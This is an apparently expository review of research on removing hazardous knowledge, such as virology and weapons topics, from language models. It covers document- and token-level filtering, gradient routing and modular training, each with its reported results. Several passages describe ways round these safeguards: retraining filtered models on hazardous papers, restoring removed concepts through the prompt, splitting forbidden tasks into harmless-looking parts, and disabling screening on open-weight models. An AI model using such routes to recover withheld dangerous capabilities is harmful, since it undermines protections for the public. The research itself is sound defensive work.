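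Removing harmless text might also hurt performance more as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, given enough computing power, large models benefit even from text that quality filters would discard. That work concerns poor writing rather than hazardous subjects, so it is only indirect evidence.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic tried the same approach on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers using F1, a score that combines the share of hazardous documents a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored 0.96 out of 1 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The researchers instead used a much smaller model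 trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected by chance. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary science, code or prose. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so the result is hard to compare with the larger drop in *Deep Ignorance*.

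The experiment also showed that a classifier's test score can be a poor predictor of how well filtering works. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the smaller model's decisions, filtering slightly raised the hazardous score instead of lowering it. The test documents were Claude's own answers to exam questions, which differ from real training data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or prompting could restore the missing knowledge, leaving that to later work.

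### Retraining on 300 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues did run those tests, retraining their models on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. These papers include the sources of the benchmark's questions, so unlike Deeb and Roger's retraining text, they supply the answers. The test therefore measures how much training a filtered model needs to catch up, not whether the facts were still in its weights.

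For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model so that its representations of hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones, which scrambles its processing much as RMU does. In a second version, the researchers added adversarial training. They disturbed the representations to draw out the unwanted knowledge and trained the model to resist.

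A little retraining returned the model with circuit breaking to the unfiltered model's original level. The filtered models also improved, but EleutherAI reports that they ended noticeably below that level. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as earlier methods, which a few hundred training steps or fewer could usually undo.

Retraining on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

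An attacker could still do far more retraining than this. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the original training, which took about 15,600 processor-hours, so the attack would take about nine processor-hours at the same speed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is no obstacle, but argue that getting good training text would be. They point to the high cost of making WMDP, but that cost includes the questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. The argument is stronger for truly dangerous material, which is harder to find and recognise.

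Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. That is about the length of a novel, far too little to teach medicine, so the model was probably mostly learning how medical papers are written. This result looks much worse for filtering than the other experiment's, but the two measured different things, and the lower figure doesn't show that facts return that quickly.

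Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen filtering by running one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about hazardous biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and raised the filtered models' scores in some tests.

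Filtering seems to suit factual knowledge better than general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour. They suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to be useful in biology, and only a small part of the training data contains them, while it can be rude without such facts. Similarly, a broad concept such as vaccination might be harder to filter out than a laboratory technique because traces of it appear in many kinds of text.

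### Putting the missing information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could use information it had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 hazardous papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

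The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. Filtering had removed their recall of the facts, but they could still use the same facts when the prompt included them.

Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this kind of result in 2024. Their argument starts from the best case, a model that has never seen the forbidden material, since no unlearning method could remove it more completely. As in their tiger example, even this model keeps the parts of the concept, so a user can restore it with a description. Shumailov and colleagues write this as

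M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

Given a suitable prompt, a model with forbidden material removed behaves like the original model. "UnUnlearning" gives the example of a model that has never seen the word "bomb" but still knows chemistry. A user can describe a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model can work out the rest. The paper calls this "ununlearning" and applies the term to knowledge the model never learned as well as to knowledge it has lost.

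The filtered models test this argument more fairly than unlearned models do, because they are closer to the best case it assumes. The open-book results support the argument only for facts supplied in the prompt. The abstracts contained the answers, and the researchers wanted questions that anyone could answer after reading them, so a model could succeed just by finding the right sentence. The bomb example requires much more, because the user gives only a description and the model has to derive something the prompt doesn't state.

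In the earlier question about an outbreak in a vaccinated town, the prompt explains only the treatment, and the model has to work out the effect on the town. But an open-book question in the style of *Deep Ignorance* would state that effect in the passage. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether their models could work out effects that the passage leaves unstated.

A filtered model might do worse if the prompt contained only a definition, because background knowledge would matter more. The filtered models already scored slightly below the unfiltered one in the open-book test, and EleutherAI suggests that the best answers may combine the supplied text with stored knowledge. However, these were 6.9-billion-parameter models without full instruction training, and newer, larger models are much better at working from a description.

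The argument also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who wants to know which mutation makes a virus more contagious can't supply that fact in a prompt. A concept with a short definition is much easier to supply. A search tool narrows this difference, because the model can look up the paper that reports the mutation.

### Defences that also block supplied information

Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, and they tended not to answer correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. The combination also worked better than filtering alone when the researchers put sixteen solved questions in the prompt or altered the models' representations.

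No combination of defences, including document filtering with circuit breaking, held up when the researchers retrained the models on hazardous papers and then also gave them the abstracts. This is probably because retraining removes the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then supply what the filter kept out.

Some unlearning methods unintentionally have the same effect on supplied information. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) supplies the removed knowledge in the prompt and finds that unlearned models can have trouble using it. The paper treats this as a defect because a user who supplies a document should get a correct answer about it, but for hazardous knowledge it is the protection a developer wants.

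EleutherAI sees an advantage in leaving a model able to reason about restricted concepts if the company keeps its weights private. The company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for approved researchers.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and responses. They expect screening to be incomplete, because the same question can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another, and a user can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Refusals can also help an attacker by revealing which recipes are dangerous. Screening does little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn the screening off.

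### What developers say about their own filters

By 2025, several large developers had said that they filter harmful text out of their training data. OpenAI said so in its documentation for the open-weight gpt-oss models. According to EleutherAI, none of these developers explained how they filtered, how much they removed or what effect it had. O'Brien wrote on LessWrong that he hadn't seen much about data filtering from developers of open models. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a released model lacks knowledge of a subject or was only trained to refuse questions about it.

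Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. It is easier to specify what to exclude for these models because they learn from biological sequences, whereas in a language model's training data the same fact can appear in a paper, a news story or a forum post.

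The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from a language model's training set, and says that filters aimed at individual harms will come later.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering training data one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework together. They warn that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets from a search tool. Researchers also still don't know which training texts produce which capabilities, so a developer can't be sure what to leave out.

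## Leaving single tokens out of training

Filtering whole documents discards harmless passages along with hazardous ones, and still leaves hazardous sentences in the documents that remain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in early 2026, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

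The training data came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. In another 40%, up to one-tenth of the tokens were medical, and in the remaining 37%, more than one-tenth were. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training pages.

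### Labelling tokens

Whether a token is medical depends on its context. "Virus", for example, may belong to virology or to computer security. Rathi and Radford needed labels for millions of tokens, so they used a ready-made sparse autoencoder, which breaks the representations in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B into about 16,000 features. One language model described the text that activated each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. The researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical ones.

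They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were four standard deviations above their average activity. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token with at least one active medical feature, and repeated this step until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" might pass the first test, and the label might then spread to "the" and then to "insert".

Running the autoencoder over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample of 128,000 documents. They used 8.2 million tokens from this sample to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. The classifier combines two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on a larger ready-made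 model. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

Rathi and Radford counted immunology, virology and treatments as medicine, but not public health or epidemiology. That boundary would split the concept of vaccination. The filter would remove text on how a weakened germ prepares the immune system, but might keep text on why an outbreak dies out in a vaccinated town.

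### Two ways to filter a token

Loss masking removes a token from the training loss but leaves it in the text the model reads:

L = −Σ m_t · log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

Here x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 if that token is medical and 1 otherwise. If "vaccinated" is the only medical token in "The nurse vaccinated the child", the model is not trained to predict it. But the model still takes the word as input when it is trained to predict "the child", so it may learn something about the word's meaning.

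The stricter variant, removal, also replaces the medical token in the input with a placeholder. The text then shows that the nurse did something to the child, but not what. This hides the word completely and makes the surrounding text harder to follow. Neither variant prevents the finished model from writing the word, as an output ban would.

### What the filtered models could still do

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size they compared loss masking, removal, document filtering and no filtering. They measured prediction loss on medical papers (the forget domain) and on papers in biology and other subjects (the retain domain). In one set of experiments with 521-million-parameter models, they varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. For the same medical loss, token filtering raised loss on biology papers less than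 document filtering did.

The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Their scores dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. The document-filtered model scored higher than they did on the American questions and on the medical part of MMLU.

The researchers also asked the models health questions that people often type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the written answers. Token filtering lowered the correctness grade about tenfold according to the main text, or up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. Relevance and coherence fell three- to fourfold. Answers to ordinary requests barely changed.

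The medical questions test recall rather than reasoning. In some of the wrong answers, the models could repeat a medical term from the question but guessed at its meaning from ordinary uses of the words. The model trained with loss masking blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media. The one trained with removal recommended regular "lung cleaning" against lung cancer. When asked how to tell a cold from COVID, both wrote about low temperatures, as did the document-filtered model.

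### Compute slowdown

Compute slowdown expresses the gap between filtered and unfiltered models as a ratio of training compute. If a filtered model needs compute C_f to reach a certain loss on the forget domain, and an unfiltered model needs C_b to reach the same loss, the slowdown is C_f/C_b.

Suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 4.0 with one unit of compute and 3.5 with ten units. Filtered models need 100 units to reach 4.0, a slowdown of 100/1 = 100, and 10,000 units to reach 3.5, a slowdown of 10,000/10 = 1,000. The slowdown grows because extra compute helps the filtered models less. If loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent α for unfiltered models and a smaller exponent β for filtered ones, the slowdown grows in proportion to C_f^(1 − β/α), where C_f is the filtered models' compute. In this example β is half of α, so the slowdown grows with the square root of C_f.

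For their 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective.

The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably relies on extending the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one in the series. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, and an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would have only about 22 million parameters.

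A gap in prediction loss also doesn't directly test reasoning. Suppose a text explains that a child received a weakened germ and now resists the real one, then continues "so the child is immune". A model that gives "immune" a probability of 50% has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69 on that word. A filtered model might give "safe" 50% and "immune" only 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9, even though "safe" also follows from the text. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their test papers, so their medical loss depends heavily on the kind of vocabulary the filter withheld. They added the exams and written questions because they recognised that prediction loss favours loss masking in particular. But they didn't test whether the model could use the missing medical knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt.

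### Relearning from medical papers

To test how well filtering resists an attacker, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles representations. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and removal 13 times as many. The RMU model started with by far the highest medical loss, but most of that increase disappeared within a few steps.

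Even so, Marosi and Antal (2026) note in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that fine-tuning brought the filtered models up to the unfiltered models' performance with less than 0.2% of the original number of training tokens. This is compatible with a 7,000-fold slowdown, because the slowdown measures how slowly a model learns medicine from the text left after filtering, whereas an attacker can fine-tune it on medical text directly.

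### Mistakes in the labels

No classifier labels every token correctly. Rathi and Radford tested how much this matters by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right 89% of the time and 10% of its labels are then flipped, its error rate rises from 11% to

1 − (0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1) = 18.8%.

Small increases in error weakened the filter considerably when the labels were good to begin with, and mattered less when they were already poor.

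A developer can compensate for a weak classifier by removing more tokens. This catches more of the medical content but also removes some harmless text, and larger models are better at learning what they need from the text that remains. So the claim that filtering tolerates noisy labels holds only if the developer filters aggressively and trains a larger model. In the experiments, aggressive filtering also harmed performance on other subjects.

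Labeling each token individually turned out to be less important. When the researchers instead gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting token classifier filtered only slightly worse, although the difference grew with model size. Token classifiers trained on labels from a much smaller model could also outperform that model, whereas document classifiers trained this way did worse than it.

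### Recognising a topic without knowing it

A model with no knowledge of a subject might fail to recognise questions about it, which would make it hard to train the model to refuse them. Earlier work found that removing toxic text from the training data can make a model worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford tested this for medicine by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then giving them new questions of both kinds.

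The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary ones poorly, and refused both almost equally often. Linear probes could identify medical tokens in the filtered models nearly as well as in the unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller in larger models.

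Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. To check, they trained probes on 61-million-parameter models to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse than those on the other models, although they could distinguish either subject from non-medical text. Similarly, a reader who knows neither Finnish nor Hungarian can see that a page isn't in English but may not know which of the two languages it is in.

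Recognising a topic in this way requires less knowledge than naming a concept. If a probe detects that a question is medical, or the model refuses to answer it, this isn't evidence that the model has medical knowledge. This is mostly good news for developers, because a filtered model can still learn to refuse a whole subject. But it may not be able to learn finer rules, such as answering questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease.

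A model that relies on unfamiliar words to recognise medical questions could also miss one that contains none, such as a plain-language question about how to protect villagers with a weakened germ. The health questions in the experiment don't test this, since people searching for medical advice usually name the illness.

### Later experiments

Since then, Glarou and Jaggi have repeated token removal on medicine to compare it with their own method. Their token filter removed 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model, while their document filter removed 20% for every model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with no filtering. It also shows how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one.

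| Parameters | Medical loss, document → token filter | Biology loss, document → token filter | Tokens needed to catch up, document → token filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 → +2.39 | +0.49 → +0.80 | 130,000 → 160,000 |
| 224 million | +1.24 → +2.47 | +0.30 → +0.61 | 120,000 → 180,000 |
| 521 million | +1.37 → +2.61 | +0.40 → +0.72 | 120,000 → 180,000 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 → +3.04 | +0.44 → +1.01 | 100,000 → 230,000 |

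Token filtering weakened the models more in medicine than document filtering did and was harder to undo, as Rathi and Radford had found. But it also roughly doubled the damage to biology, so these results don't confirm that it is more selective. The filters differed in strength, which makes a direct comparison difficult. Token filtering also made relearning only modestly harder. At 1.03 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 2.2 times as many tokens to relearn as the document-filtered one, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply almost nine times as many at 1.8 billion.

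*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that filtering also has a larger effect on larger models when the data are not text. The study removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the removed proteins reversed this loss for about $80 or less.

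The protein results seem to contradict Rathi and Radford's on one point. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, while larger language models needed a smaller share. Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies calculate the share. Every protein model trained on the same number of tokens, but larger language models trained on more. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed to undo token filtering rose from 160,000 to 230,000 as the models grew, but as a share of the original training tokens it fell from about 0.007% to 0.001%.

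### How much the rest of the data teaches

Marosi and Antal asked how much of a withheld skill a model learns from the rest of its training data. They trained models on records of chess games, with one token per move, and used a method like loss masking to withhold the training signal for every move by a player in check. This applied to about 7% of positions.

A 64-million-parameter model trained this way gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, while a fully trained model gave them 2%. But when there were at least two legal replies, the legal reply it ranked highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had largely failed to learn to respond to check, but it had learned from other positions most of what makes one reply better than another, and its low score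 on the withheld skill did not reflect this knowledge.

When the researchers restored the training signal late in training, the chess models needed at most 0.8% of the tokens that a new model needed to learn the skill, or 3.1% to 7.5% including the steps needed to restart training. As a control, the researchers also taught the models a scrambled version of the rule, which was equally hard for a new model. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. So their general knowledge of chess had prepared them for this particular skill, rather than just making them quick to learn anything new.

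Marosi and Antal argue that this explains both of Rathi and Radford's trends, the growing slowdown and the easier relearning. As models improve, a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one on the withheld skill. In chess, the filtered model's odds of choosing a legal reply over one that left the king in danger fell from about 13% of the unfiltered model's odds to about 1.4%. But the same general progress helps the filtered model learn the skill quickly once someone supplies the data.

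A 7-billion-parameter language model trained with only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language, showed a similar pattern. It closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% as many tokens as an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. At first, 18% of the programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of its original training tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%. Writing a program that compiles requires more than recalling facts, so this is some evidence that filtering also delays the learning of skills.

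Withholding the data still worked better than removing the skill later. Chess models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it.

### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine may be an easier target than the knowledge that worries developers, because it is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary and plenty of labelled text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A sparse autoencoder may also have no features for a specialised weapons technique, in which case developers would have to rely on coarser labels. Chen and colleagues filtered text about actual weapons, but they removed whole documents rather than single tokens.

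The results also may not apply to the largest models. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer building the most capable model yet has no stronger model to provide labels. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two related open questions: whether models that learn from fewer examples need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data.

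Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if a model can work around the missing knowledge. Such a model would have to reason about the forbidden subject at length instead of recalling an answer, and its written reasoning would give a monitoring system more chances to detect this. They haven't tested this, and monitoring, like other kinds of screening, wouldn't protect an open-weight model.

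## Confining knowledge to removable parts of the network

A filtered model never learns the withheld subject, so a developer who also wants a version for vaccine researchers has to train a second model. The developer can instead train one model on everything and control which weights learn from the restricted text. Those weights can then be deleted from the public version and kept in the researchers' version.

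### Choosing which weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed the general method in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient for every weight, which determines how much that weight changes. Gradient routing applies a mask that depends on the text, so that weights whose gradients are masked with 0 stay the same while those masked with 1 change as usual. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, so it can apply its general knowledge of English to a restricted document without adding to that knowledge.

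Cloud and colleagues tried this on virology with a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens, including "vaccine", "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's hazardous biology papers (by 1.69). To repair the damage, the researchers trained the model on web text for 32 steps. They then retrained it on two of the biology papers, after which the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

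The effect was selective but modest. The model gave the right token about 17% less probability on biology papers and about 3% less on web text. The biology figure was almost the same when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than those words.

### A worked example

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the subject that the developer wants to remove. The table shows what happens to these designated weights, and to the remaining general weights, when the subject is vaccination.

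| Document | Label | Designated weights | General weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination lesson | Vaccination | Learn | Stay the same |
| Bread recipe | General | Switched off | Learn |
| Either document | None | Learn | Learn |
| Vaccination lesson | General, by mistake | Switched off | Learn |
| Bread recipe | Vaccination, by mistake | Learn | Stay the same |

Suppose the model's score for the correct next word in a vaccination lesson is r + f, where r is a general weight and f is a designated one. The score should be 10. At the start, r = 2 and f = 0, so the error is 8. Each training step adds a tenth of the error to every weight that can learn.

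After one marked lesson, r is still 2 and f is 0.8. One unmarked lesson instead raises both weights by 0.8, so r is 2.8. Deleting f brings the score back to 2 after the marked lesson, but only down to 2.8 after the unmarked one. The extra 0.8 is leakage, meaning knowledge from an unmarked document that stays in the general weights.

If the unmarked lesson comes later, after marked lessons have raised f to 7, the error is 10 − 2 − 7 = 1, so r rises by only 0.1. The general weight changes little because the designated weight already predicts most of the text.

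A lesson wrongly labeled "general" gets no such protection. Training switches f off for that lesson, so the error is 8 again and r rises by the full 0.8, however much f has learned. Under these rules, a developer who is unsure about a document should leave it unmarked. If the developer marks a bread recipe as vaccination, the model loses what it learned from the recipe when the developer deletes f.

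### Why unmarked text can settle in the designated part

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on marked text builds features in the designated weights. Those features also help predict related unmarked text, and the smaller error means that training does less to develop the same features in the general weights. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of a model's representations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

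Absorption is the main reason to route marked documents instead of filtering them out. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mentioned forests or trees. When they marked only some of these stories, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text. When they marked every forest story, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining, and routing did no better than RMU after they adjusted for the general damage.

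The effect depends on the designated weights being active when the model reads unmarked text. The same experiment included DEMix, an older design that runs either the restricted neurons or the general ones, never both, so its general neurons had to learn the unmarked forest stories alone. Unless the researchers had marked every forest story, deleting the restricted neurons improved the model's predictions of forest stories, because the general neurons had learned them from more text.

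Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how much unmarked text changed each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Text from the restricted subject mainly changed the designated weights. However, restricted and ordinary text changed the general weights by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with how little restricted knowledge those weights ended up with. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

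### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a 64-million-parameter model that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they deleted the designated weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

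965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from every document the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unmarked, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

A small leakage can still matter when there is a lot of unmarked text. With 40% of the Spanish unmarked, a leakage of 0.02 would be equivalent to 5.7 million tokens of Spanish. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because the two share few words, whereas a lesson on vaccination shares most of its words with the rest of medicine.

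The harder test was to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. A topic classifier labelled each article, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training an unfiltered model would have needed to predict each kind of article equally well. A negative figure means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

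| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It also lost a little general ability, whereas the filtered models gained some because they used the saved training time on other articles. SGTM gave a similar result when the researchers targeted articles on warfare instead.

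They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed about two-thirds that much to recover. Some of this resistance to relearning came from SGTM's slightly weaker general performance. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, at about SGTM's level of general ability, SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had disrupted some biology knowledge without removing it.

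However, SGTM wasn't a good way to produce two useful models from one run. Before the deletion, the version meant to know biology predicted it only as well as an unfiltered model with 85% less training, because so few weights could learn from the marked articles. A looser variant with more designated neurons was equivalent to an unfiltered model with 30% less training, but the deletion then removed less biology (88%, compared with 99%).

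### Sixteen versions from one training run

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for producing several useful versions of a language model. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each restricted subject. Most of the researchers work at the software company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the research.

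When the model trains on virology text, its general weights and its virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from all of this text, but the general weights learn from only some of it, about half in the main experiment. On ordinary text, training occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works equally well with and without it.

Letting more of the restricted text reach the general weights makes the model more useful but removes less of the restricted knowledge. Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which is how far through its training an unfiltered model was when it reached the same loss. A ratio of 1 matches the finished unfiltered model. In a test on children's stories, raising the share of restricted text that reached the general weights from none to all increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics the model was meant to keep,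 but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics.

The next table gives the results for these stories with the share set at 30%. "Separate filtering" trains a new model for each version. LoRA starts from a filtered model and trains a small set of added weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes an already trained model uncertain about forbidden text.

| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
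|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even models that never saw the topic scored 0.78, because most of what helps to predict a children's story is the same whatever the story is about. A ratio of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 77% of its knowledge about the topic. The useful comparison is with separate filtering, which GRAM nearly matched in every column.

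The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each restricted subject. GRAM again performed about as well as separately filtered models, which took five training runs, one with no restricted subject and four with one subject each.

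Since each of the four modules can be on or off, a single GRAM run produces 2⁴ = 16 configurations. The main tests covered the five versions above and a sixth with every module on. With all four on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone. LoRA got worse on every subject when the researchers combined its added weights.

To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models, while fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect. This attack was far weaker than the one in the Wikipedia experiment, which used 92 million tokens, and the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more, even from a filtered model.

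Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind the unfiltered model on the removed subjects and recovered less after fine-tuning. The weaker recovery is partly due to the test, because the half-million fine-tuning tokens were about a fifth of what the smallest unfiltered model had trained on for each subject, but only 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes also had only one run each. The researchers point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

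### When half the labels are missing

GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering treated the unlabelled half as general text, so the model learned the restricted subjects from it and reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on them. GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with every module switched on, and its ratio on those subjects was 0.60 after the researchers deleted the modules. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99.

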